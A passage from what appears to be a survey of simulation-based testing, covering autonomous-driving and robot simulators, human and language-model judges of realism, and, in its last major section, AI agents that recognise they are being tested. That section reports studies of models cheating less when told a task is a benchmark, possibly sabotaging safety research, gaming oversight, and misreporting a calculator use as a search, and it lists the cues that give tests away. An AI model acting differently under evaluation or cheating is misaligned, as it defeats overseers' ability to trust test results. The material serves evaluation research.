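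The tester describes the situation as a program in the Scenic language, for example "a car 4 to 10 metres ahead, not in a junction". Each real image has a label listing the position, heading and type of every object, and the label matches if the program could have generated it. The image may contain extra vehicles, as long as each object in the program corresponds to a different object in the label. To keep the search manageable, the software checks features one at a time, each after the ones it depends on. It first checks whether the recording car's position is possible, then its heading, then whether the other car's position is possible given the first two. It rejects the image at the first contradiction.

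The method works for cameras, lidar and radar because it searches the labels instead of the sensor data. But it ignores any feature that the labels don't record. Suppose that, in simulation, a detector misses pedestrians in dark coats beside a parked van. If the labels don't record clothing, the search will return pedestrians beside parked vans whatever they are wearing, and the detector may find nearly all of them. The tester could then wrongly conclude that the failure occurs only in simulation.

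Kim and colleagues' version also handles only single moments, so it can't check whether a car would have braked in time. And the search may return nothing for the rare situations testers most want to check.

### Ranking robots in generated video

Robot developers often want to know which of several policies is best at tasks such as putting a banana in a box. Real trials are slow because someone has to reset the objects after each one. *SIMPLER* (2024) was an early attempt to compare the scores of such policies in a physics simulator with their scores on real robots. Researchers have since tried the same comparison with world models in place of the physics simulator.

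*GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats the correlation between real and simulated success rates, across a set of policies, as the main measure of such a simulator. If policy $i$ has a real success rate $x_i$ and a simulated one $y_i$, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real results equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, even if the simulated values are wrong. For example, if three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality and 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in simulation, their real and simulated success rates are perfectly correlated. A developer could use that simulator to pick the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy is good enough to use.

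Reported correlations between simulated and real robot results are very high. *RoboWorld* (2026) evaluated eight policies in closed loop, and their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-world trials. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies on 90 matched real sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983. Its test was easier in one respect, because the world model received the starting image and a policy's sequence of actions, so the policy didn't have to choose its actions from generated images.

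In both studies, a language model that can interpret images judged whether the robot in the video had succeeded. The correlation therefore reflects the judge's errors as well as the world model's. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) tests its judge separately by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of people who watched the same videos.

Other high correlations compare simulated results with those from another simulator, not with real ones. *BWM* (2026) compares six world models with the simulator RoboTwin and reports correlations from 0.483 to 0.986, with 0.978 for its own model. Each figure comes from only five policies. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for 0.978 runs from about 0.70 to 0.999, so the ranking of the best models is unreliable.

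A high correlation can also hide a wrong choice. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies from the same 300 starting positions in a conventional simulator and in two world models. One of these, a publicly available video model adapted to the task, had a correlation of 0.91. But it underestimated the three best policies, with these results:

| Success rate in the conventional simulator | Success rate in the world model |
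|---|---|
| 85.0% | 66.7% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 79.0% | 67.0% |

A developer who used this world model would rank the best of the three last. The correlation is high mainly because the eight policies range from 29.3% to 85.0%, which makes it easy to tell a poor policy from a good one, but developers more often have to choose between two similar versions. PrimeSim's own model ordered all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 percentage points on average, although the reference was again a simulator.

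*Mean maximum rank violation* measures how much such mistakes matter. For each policy, one finds the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real difference in score between it and any of them (*SimFoundry*, 2026). The measure is the average of these differences. With the conventional simulator in the table as the reference, the 85% policy wrongly ranks below both others, so its largest difference is 6 points. The figures for the 82% and 79% policies are 3 and 6, which gives an average of 5 points, or 0.05. Swapping two nearly equal policies raises the measure only slightly, while ranking a poor policy above a good one raises it a lot. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a value of 0.002 against real results.

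World models may also overestimate how well policies perform. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies attempted four tasks, each from 20 matched starting positions, and scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality. The paper argues that this doesn't matter if one policy is clearly better than another. That is reasonable for ranking, but 20 trials are too few to separate similar policies. A policy that succeeds in 14 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. The starting positions also came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the simulator predicts performance from unfamiliar ones.

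None of these correlations shows whether a policy fails in the same situations in simulation and reality. As in the example with 100 scenarios, a policy could drop the banana in 20% of both real and simulated trials, but from mostly different starting positions. Such a simulation may be adequate for choosing a policy, but it is not adequate for repairing one.

### Should testers trust only failures that several simulators find?

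In 2021, Borg and colleagues tested one pedestrian detector in two simulators. The survey concludes from several such studies that the choice of simulator can also change the result. One response is to report only failures that occur in more than one simulator.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) checks for agreement between simulators during the search for failures. Its tool, MultiSim, tested three lane-keeping systems with combinations of three simulators. A failure counted as valid if it didn't depend on the simulator. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for an existing method that uses several simulators and 47% for a search in one. Valid failures might still not occur on a road because, as the survey also points out, agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with physical results.

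Requiring simulators to agree removes failures from the list, including some real ones. In the earlier example, a simulator catches 8 of 20 real failures and raises 12 false alarms in the 80 other scenarios. The example can be extended with a second simulator that is equally accurate and makes its errors independently.

| Rule for reporting a failure | Real failures found | Real failures missed | False alarms |
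|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator reports it | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Both report it | 3.2 | 16.8 | 1.8 |
| At least one of two reports it | 12.8 | 7.2 | 22.2 |

If both must agree, 64% of the reported failures are real instead of 40%, but the testers miss nearly 17 of the 20 real failures. If either is enough, they miss only about 7 but must check more false alarms.

The independence assumption is optimistic because simulators can share flaws. Two simulators that both use perfect depth readings will miss the same failures, and two that render darkness badly in the same way will raise the same false alarms. If two simulators always agree, the second adds no information. Agreement is therefore a sensible way to decide which failures to investigate first, but a scenario that fails in only one simulator shouldn't count as a pass.

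### Did better-looking images reduce the gap?

In the small-car experiment, more realistic camera input coincided with better predictions. Lambertenghi and colleagues scored how closely the images resembled real ones in structure, on a scale where 1 means identical. For scenes with obstacles, the simulated images scored 0.21 and the mixed-reality images 0.93. The real car drove in both set-ups, so the false alarms probably disappeared because the sensor data changed. But the mixed-reality images scored high because most of the scene was real, so the experiment shows that real backgrounds helped, but not how much a better graphics engine would have helped.

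The TNO results are less encouraging. Fokkinga and colleagues considered their simulated images realistic to the human eye, and thought their rain looked more realistic than the rain in the virtual copies of KITTI. But the detector's scores still changed in the wrong way at night and in rain.

More stable video predictions may make simulated robot tests more accurate. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) retrained a world model to keep its predictions stable over many steps, and its results matched real ones better than the baseline's did. The comparison covered three policies on three tasks, with only five real runs for each combination, and the tasks were still easier in both versions of the model than in reality.

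When a test is close to the line between pass and fail, a small timing error can affect the result more than anything visible in a single image. In the parked-van example, making the pedestrian more lifelike would not correct a wrong braking delay in the simulator.

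## What can a person learn by watching simulated runs?

An engineer watching a replay can look for faults in the simulator, such as a pedestrian passing through the side of a van, and for possible faults in the driving software, such as the car not slowing down for the pedestrian. Simulation engineers have a set of visual checks for simulator faults, and *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) defines the main ones.

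### Checking a simulation by eye

*Animation* shows the model's behaviour over time. An engineer can use it to spot gross errors, such as a car that sinks into the road, but Sargent warns that people can usually watch only a short part of a run and may not see everything the model does. *Operational graphics* plot performance measures during the run. In the van scenario, a graph of the car's speed would show when braking began more precisely than the animation does.

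To check *face validity*, the engineer asks people who know the real system whether the model and its results seem reasonable. They usually know which way a result should change, and often roughly by how much. An experienced driver knows that a car takes longer to stop on a wet road, but probably couldn't say whether a stopping distance of 8.7 metres ought to be 9.5. *BÜYÜK ÖLÇEKLİ BENZETİM PROJELERİNDE GÖRÜNÜŞ GEÇERLEME*, a Turkish review of face validation in large simulations such as war games, concludes that nobody can propose a standard method for face validation, although it suggests a process for making the results more measurable.

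In a *Turing test*, experts look at real and simulated results and try to tell which are which. If they succeed, the simulation differs visibly from reality, but if they fail, it may still differ in ways they can't see.

Sargent prefers statistical comparisons with real data because they don't depend on anyone's impression. But engineers often have too little real data for them, so they most often compare graphs by eye.

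### Realistic behaviour can look fake

People can see a difference between real and simulated behaviour and still misidentify which is real. In *A Turing Test for Crowds*, Webster and Amos (2019) showed 384 students six pairs of videos in which circles with arrows represented people seen from above. One video in each pair replayed the movements of real people crossing a university hall, and the other showed a simulated crowd. Guessing which was real would give three right answers on average, but the students averaged 1.6. 140 students got all six wrong and 14 got all six right, whereas guessing would produce only about 12 such students in total. This suggests that many students could distinguish the two kinds of crowd, but most of them mistook the simulated crowds for the real ones.

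The students' comments show that they made this mistake because they expected real people to walk smoothly, know where they were going and keep out of each other's way. In the recordings, people stood around, changed direction abruptly and passed close to one another. The students weren't crowd experts, and Sargent's version of the test calls for knowledgeable judges. Even so, a tester who judges scenarios by eye could make the same mistake, rejecting a pedestrian who hesitates and turns back and approving one who crosses at a steady 1.5 metres a second.

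Generated driving can also look convincing on video. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021), 21 people tried to tell replays of real motorway merging from generated versions and were right only 55.7% of the time. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), viewers rated twelve bird's-eye videos of dangerous encounters, and the median scores for generated and real movements were similar.

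In *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol*, Tang, Zillmann and colleagues (2026) argue that people watching video miss differences they would notice if they could interact with the other driver. They had 30 people drive in a simulator alongside a car controlled either by a person in another room or by a driver model. The participants believed that software controlled every car, and they rated the model as significantly less realistic than the person. If low realism ratings are counted as guesses of "model" and high ones as guesses of "human", with neutral ratings left out, the participants were right 67.3% of the time. Tang and colleagues describe this as a failure to distinguish the two reliably, although random guessing would be right only about half the time.

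The participants also talked while they drove. Their comments may be more useful to engineers than a realism score such as 4 out of 7, which doesn't show what to fix. Fifteen people noticed that the model's car sometimes failed to join the motorway and then drove along the hard shoulder or vanished. The model had no way of dealing with a failed merge. Eight complained that the car ignored their indicator. The simulator never passed the signal to the model.

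### Fifty people rate a simulated car

These studies concern the realism of the surroundings. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2023) examines how people judge the tested car. It compares the judgements of 50 participants with a common automatic rule that fails a run if the car leaves its lane.

The participants watched runs in two simulators: BeamNG.tech, which models how vehicles bend and break, and CARLA, which treats them as rigid. They first used an ordinary screen, then a virtual-reality headset that showed the car from outside, and then the headset with a view from the driver's seat. In each view, they saw a practice run, a run without obstacles and a run with obstacles. They rated the last two from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In CARLA, they also had runs where they could control the car's speed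 from a keyboard while the software steered.

In the results below, $p$ is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect.

| Comparison | Safety ratings |
|---|---|
| Car left its lane or stayed in it | Significantly lower when it left |
| Obstacles or none, when the car left its lane | Much lower with obstacles ($p = 3.5 \times 10^{-16}$) |
| Obstacles or none, when the car stayed in its lane | No significant difference |
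| Headset or screen | No significant difference ($p = 0.16$) |
| Viewer could control the speed or not | Higher with control ($p = 0.013$) |

The viewers broadly agreed with the lane rule, but they thought it worse to leave the lane where there was something to hit, a distinction the rule does not make. Birchler and colleagues also show two runs that pass the rule because the car stays in its lane, but that few people would call safe. In one, the car ignores a speed bump and approaches solid posts at 50 km/h, and in the other it runs a red light.

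Participants gave higher ratings when they could control the speed, which may be partly justified, since they could slow the car down. But those ratings reflect the person and the software together, so a developer can't use them to judge the software alone. The participants also did these runs after the others, so practice may explain some of the difference.

Birchler and colleagues then sorted the participants' comments on realism. The largest group, 46 comments, was about how things such as cars and scenery looked. Another 27 were about the physics of movement and crashes, and 25 were about the number and placement of objects. Only 10 were about traffic rules and common sense, although participants saw cars ignore stop signs and crash at roundabouts. People seem to think of appearance first when asked about realism, so testers who want to know whether the movements are realistic should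 ask about movement specifically. The study doesn't show that better graphics would change participants' safety ratings, because nobody rated the same run with different graphics.

In the master's thesis behind the study, *Safety Perception in Virtual Reality Testing of Self-Driving Cars*, Mohammed (2026) also reports that participants found the failed runs less realistic. Perhaps the simulators handled crashes badly, or participants found it hard to believe that a self-driving car would drive like that. If the second explanation is right, a tester who discarded runs that looked unrealistic would discard the most important ones.

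Most participants came from academic computer science, and those aged 18 to 30 rated the runs as 17% more realistic than older participants did. Birchler and colleagues presented the same experiment again at a conference in 2025, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

Other research suggests that how a simulation is presented can affect people's reactions. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), participants pressed a trigger when they felt threatened by a large driverless factory vehicle. The most aggressive approach drew the strongest response both in reality and in a headset, but participants pressed the trigger in 90% of headset trials, 15 percentage points more than in reality. Sound may also matter, as *Bridging the Gap between Micro-scale Traffic Simulation and 4D Digital Cityscapes* (2026) reports that it correlated with people's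 willingness to cross a virtual street. Testers who use ratings to compare two versions of the software should therefore keep the display and sound the same.

### What a replay leaves out

Suppose the car stops just short of the pedestrian in two replays that look identical. In the first, it detected her and braked. In the second, it braked only because it misclassified the van's shadow as an obstacle, and it never detected her. A viewer would pass both runs, but on a cloudy day, without the shadow, the second car would hit her.

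Small differences in timing are also hard to see. In the earlier braking example, a delay of 0.2 seconds left the car 35 centimetres short of the pedestrian. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, it would touch her. In a replay at 30 frames a second, the extra delay lasts one and a half frames.

A person watching a simulated run may not notice a near miss. If a bird's-eye view fits 50 metres of road into 1,000 pixels, a gap of 35 centimetres is 7 pixels wide, and it shrinks further if the view covers a larger area. In *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2023), five software engineers testing simulated drones found it difficult to follow their flight paths when the drones were far apart. The engineers then analysed the automatically generated test report.

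### The runs that nobody watched

Watching takes a lot of time. *scenoRITA* (2021), which describes a test generator, reports that people replayed and checked 23% of the generated scenarios. Each replay took 1.5 to 2 minutes to check, for a total of 135 hours. At that rate, checking all the scenarios would have taken about 590 hours.

If developers watch 300 simulated runs and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The zero-failure formula gives this bound only for runs drawn at random in proportion to how often each situation occurs in use, not for runs picked for a demonstration.

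The calculation also assumes that the viewer notices every failure. If she misses half of them, 300 apparently clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 2%. Even 1% is a weak bound. If each run represents driving past one parked van, a car that fails 1% of the time and passes 50 vans a day would fail every other day on average. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, someone would have to watch about 300,000 runs. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

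### Better ways to watch

Engineers can show part of what the system perceived by drawing its internal estimates over the replay. For a car with separate perception and planning modules, these could include a box around each detected object and a line for the planned path. In the shadow example, the viewer would see a box on the empty road and none around the pedestrian.

Even if both had boxes, the viewer wouldn't know which one made the car brake. A tester could find out by deleting the pedestrian from the planner's list of objects and repeating the run. If the car brakes just as hard, the braking didn't depend on her. End-to-end systems are harder to test this way because they may have no such list.

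Software can group similar runs so that people have fewer replays to watch. *Dynasto* (2026) translates each run into a sequence of events and groups failures by these sequences, because comparing raw positions may make two runs look unrelated even if another car cuts in during both, at slightly different sideways distances. If 5,000 failures fell into 20 groups, an engineer could watch three from each group in two hours.

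*Visual analytics* combines this kind of automatic sorting with charts that people can search and explore. *scenario.center* (2024) similarly lets users search a database of recorded traffic for a type of situation. They get a timeline with a bar for each encounter between the car and another road user, along with a generated video. With a tool like this for test runs, an engineer could find every run in which the car braked within 10 metres of a pedestrian and watch only those moments.

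A computed measure of difficulty could also help people choose which runs to watch. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues, 2021) calculates which safe paths a car could still take from different moments in a scenario, and derives measures of difficulty from those paths. It reports that these measures correlate strongly with human intuition. A sudden fall in the number of safe paths could lead a viewer to a near miss she would otherwise overlook.

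Such tools can sort runs only by features that somebody has chosen to compute, so engineers should also watch a random sample of the runs that passed. They might find a fault that none of those features captures.

It also helps to write the pass criteria before anyone watches. Sargent similarly advises engineers to specify a simulation model's required accuracy before they start building it or soon afterwards. Viewers can interpret "Was this safe?" differently, but "Did the car begin to slow before it reached the van?" is easier to answer consistently, and the developer can see from a "no" what went wrong.

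Several people should rate each run without consulting one another. In *From Particles to Perils*, the 30 drivers rated twelve videos and had to give a reason for any rating below neutral. The researchers measured the drivers' agreement with a form of *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. For two raters, the basic formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of runs on which they agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each rater passes 90% of the runs. Even if they decided at random, they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of them. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only $0.03/0.18$, or about 0.17. An agreement rate that sounds high can therefore mean that the raters hardly agree about which runs are bad.

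However, high agreement doesn't make the raters right. Many of the students in the crowd experiment agreed about which crowds were real but were wrong.

### Can a language model rate realism?

Language models could rate far more scenarios than people can. Wu and colleagues used their tool DriveRLR to test how stable such ratings are. It turns the numbers that describe a driving scenario into text and prompts a language model several times to judge whether the scenario is realistic. It then does the same with slightly altered versions of the scenario.

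GPT-5 succeeded in 61% of its assessments, Mistral Small 3.2 in 74% and Llama 4 Maverick in 80%. On a robustness scale from −5 to 20, where consistent and confident answers score higher, the three models scored between 10.7 and 12.9. The results also depended on the road, with GPT-5 scoring 16.9 on one and 7.2 on another.

These figures don't show how well the models recognise an unrealistic scenario. Wu and colleagues took the scenarios from a dataset with realism constraints and treated them all as realistic, so a program that always answered "realistic" would have a perfect success rate. They also had no human ratings for comparison. GPT-5's lower score could mean it is a worse judge than the others or a stricter one.

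Some of the altered scenarios may not have been realistic either. In the paper's example, the tool multiplies a vehicle's position by 1.01. If the vehicle is 300 metres from the map's origin, that moves it 3 metres, which could put it in the next lane.

A better test would include scenarios with known faults and compare the models' answers with those of people who had watched the same runs. But a language model that learned to agree with untrained viewers might also learn to give higher ratings to pedestrians who never hesitate. For now, these ratings are better used to decide which scenarios people should check first than to discard scenarios automatically.

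### Viewers or automatic rules?

Automatic rules work best for anything that testers can define in advance. A program applies the same threshold to every run and can measure a 35-centimetre gap exactly. In the scenoRITA check, the program's reported violations matched what people saw in every replay. But the researchers chose runs in which the program had reported at least one violation, so the check provides little evidence about whether the program missed violations in the runs it passed.

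Rules can also have loopholes. A car that never moves will pass a "no collision" rule in many scenarios, so Majumdar and colleagues add a second rule that requires the car to travel a minimum distance. Somebody has to think of each loophole before writing a rule to close it, but a person watching the replay would see immediately that the car was standing still.

Watching simulated runs is most useful for discovering which rules are missing. Suppose someone watches 300 randomly chosen runs that passed every rule and notices that in two of them the car crosses a speed bump at 50 km/h. Two cases are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. But an engineer can write a rule for it and apply the rule to 100,000 stored runs without simulating them again, as long as the logs include the car's speed and the positions of the bumps. Every later version of the software then gets the same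 check.

Some judgements are hard to turn into rules, such as whether the Santa Monica car showed appropriate caution near a school. A car could obey a maximum speed set for driving beside parked vehicles and still drive in a way a careful person would object to. Developers need people to judge such cases, preferably people who know how children behave outside schools and who didn't help to build the car. Sargent likewise recommends that, when the stakes are high, an independent team decide whether a simulation model is valid.

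## What changes when the tested system can recognise a simulation?

Developers now use language models as *agents*, which read files, run code or answer customers on somebody's behalf, and they test these agents in simulated offices, websites and conversations. If an unrealistic detail leads an agent to infer that it is in a test, it may act differently, and the test results will then be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use. An unrealistic detail such as a badly rendered pedestrian can also mislead a car's detector, but the driving software has no concept of a test, so it won't suspect one and drive more carefully.

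### Building a scene for an agent

A scenario for an agent usually consists of a task, some tools, a simulated user and a planted difficulty, such as a chance to cheat. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant in an AI company would sabotage safety research. A task might be to write training data that makes a model less inclined to preserve itself, and the planted difficulty is the opportunity to do the job badly. In some versions, that model is the tested model itself.

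A second language model, the evaluator, simulates everything else. It writes the user's messages and makes up the contents of any file the tested model opens. A third model searches the record for sabotage, and people read runs that it flags. In this study, every flagged run they read was a false alarm.

The set-up extends Petri, an open-source tool released in 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Petri lets the evaluator rewind a conversation and try again if the tested model refuses or remarks that it is in a test, which complicates measuring how often models recognise a test. If the model mentions a test on the first attempt but not on the second, the recognition rate is 0% counting only the last attempt, 100% counting any attempt, and 50% averaging over both. Souly and colleagues report the three measures separately.

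### What gives a test away

Some clues come from the simulated environment. In the standard version of Petri, the evaluator sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results or didn't act like a real user. Souly and colleagues reduced these clues by copying the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, a real programming assistant.

Other clues come from the task, and these are harder to remove. Few people ask an assistant to alter the values of its successor, so a model could reasonably classify such a request as a likely test, even if the files look convincing.

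The form of a request can reveal to a system that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" had this effect. Asking one question after another can also reveal a test. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a tester put all the scenarios to a character played by a language model in one continuous conversation, and the character remarked on the "lightning round" of scenarios.

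A newer model may recognise a simulation that an earlier one did not. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its newer models more easily detect inconsistent tool results, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response.

### How often do models recognise a test?

Researchers can ask a model whether an exchange was a test, or wait for it to raise the possibility itself. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Souly and colleagues reused their questions, and also showed models two records and asked which was more likely to come from a test. On everyday programming tasks, most models did worse than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could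 tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the stakes were so high.

Without being asked, the same pre-release model mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of runs, or 17.1% when it reasoned before answering. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared both kinds of measurement on GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read complete records and classified them, while a monitor searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test.

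| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Scenarios rebuilt from real use | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for covert misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on a score | 100% | 1.2% |

The model could identify practically every traditional test when asked but usually didn't mention it while working. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards can't show whether it recognised the test while it was answering. A model's silence is also weak evidence that it didn't, because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied distinguished internally between tests and real use. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment because the model too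 often spoke of being in a test.

### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

A model that recognises every test but behaves as usual will still give accurate results. Let $r$ be the share of runs in which the model believes it is in a test, $b_1$ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and $b_0$ its rate in the others. The overall rate is $b_0 + r(b_1 - b_0)$. If $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the same in tests and in real use, the error in the test result is

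$$(r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{real}})(b_1 - b_0).$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and 2% when it does. If it suspects a test in 60% of test runs and 5% of real cases, it will misbehave in 5.2% of test runs and 9.6% of real cases.

Developers report more about $r$ than about $b_1 - b_0$. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does separate *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, from *oversight gaming*, in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a measure that combines recognition with its effects. A judge searched the model's internal states for signs that a belief that it was being tested had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found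 such signs in 43% of audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. A choice to add a warning and a choice not to cheat could both count.

An experiment can settle the direction by changing only the model's belief. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% instead of 57%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers only one task, and the models were told about the benchmark rather than having to recognise it themselves.

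Anthropic has also suppressed a model's internal signals of test recognition. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to a passage of the Opus 4.6 system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. But wondering whether a request is a test may also be part of how it spots misuse. If so, it would do the same with real users, and the tests would be accurate.

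Recognition can also make a model look worse. Infobae describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models said they were being tested. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than recognising it. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was to resist malicious instructions. In the latter runs, they may well have treated the warning as a trick.

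Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests to real cases only approximately, so some tests may have been harder, and recognition may not explain the whole gap. Suppose a model says it recognises a simulation in 70% of tests and 15% of real cases, and succeeds 25 points less often in tests. By the formula above, recognition could explain the full 25 points only if it lowered the model's success rate by about 45 points.

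### Simulated users are too easy to please

An agent's results also depend on whoever plays the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 language models in the same role. For each habit, such as politeness or sharing details early, they compared the model's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

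$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

If people express frustration in 30% of conversations and simulated users do so in 10%, the score is 50. The overall index also covers the agent's success rate and users' ratings of it afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave higher ratings than people did. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. However, the people in the study were paid to play a part, and a traveller who has really lost a booking might be even harder to deal with.

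Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English, so a good average could hide poor service to them.

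### Starting from real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid inventing users by starting with real conversations from which OpenAI has removed identifying details. They cut each one off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Other models then count how often each type of misbehaviour occurs in these replies, which gives a forecast that the developers can check after release. GPT-5.2 judged scenarios made this way to be simulated about as rarely as it did real conversations (second row of the table above).

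When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator and misrepresenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software.

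Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues gave the model simulating the tools the original record, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool results and read-only access to online services. Another model tried to tell simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

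Even perfect copies of past conversations contain few rare, serious failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 90% chance of containing none. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities, and outsiders rarely have access to these records. In one study, estimates based on a public collection of older chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data.

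Developers can also build tests from real incidents. OpenAI reports that improving a model on such tests made it behave more safely in use, though the tests start from failures that somebody has already noticed.

### Filtering out unrealistic details

Testers who have to invent a scenario can screen it for realism. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a classifier checks each of the evaluator's moves and requests a rewrite if one looks implausible. The developers also rewrote the scenario descriptions, for example by adding specific names and places. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs that the model recognised the simulation by a median of 47.3%, which would take a rate of 30% down to about 16%.

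The filter can weaken the test it is meant to improve. To make the temptations less obvious, the developers placed them later and surrounded them with routine material, and some models then missed them. If the agent never notices the unlocked safe, the run doesn't show whether the agent would steal. Anthropic also chose its changes by looking at references to being tested in the models' outputs, and has no firm evidence of how much those changes reduce recognition that doesn't appear in the outputs.

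Giving the evaluator real materials may work better than a filter. In an experiment Anthropic published later, the evaluator received real instructions, tool definitions and code. Its average win rate in realism comparisons rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the tested models cheated about as often as before. The earlier, less realistic audits may therefore not have been so misleading about that kind of cheating. According to Anthropic, Petri now has an add-on, Dish, that runs tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software.

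### Claiming less

Testers can also limit what they conclude. Souly and colleagues report no sabotage by four models in their tasks, but warn that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it. OpenAI revised the Astra system card six days after publication to add that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Such statements are accurate, but a developer still has to decide whether to let the agent do work that the tests didn't cover. The narrow claim is also weakest for the most dangerous tasks, because models most readily take these for tests. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if models would be equally suspicious of the same tasks in real use. That may hold while such requests are rare. Once companies routinely give agents such work, the agents will have less reason to suspect a test, and the earlier results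 may no longer describe their behaviour.

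## When is the evidence from simulation sufficient?

Developers eventually have to stop testing and decide whether to release a system. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed had no established way to tell when their scenarios were comprehensive enough. Developers can measure *coverage*, the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised. But coverage can be high even if the set was poorly chosen, the simulator was inaccurate, or the car failed the tests.

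### Full marks with a dangerous pair missing

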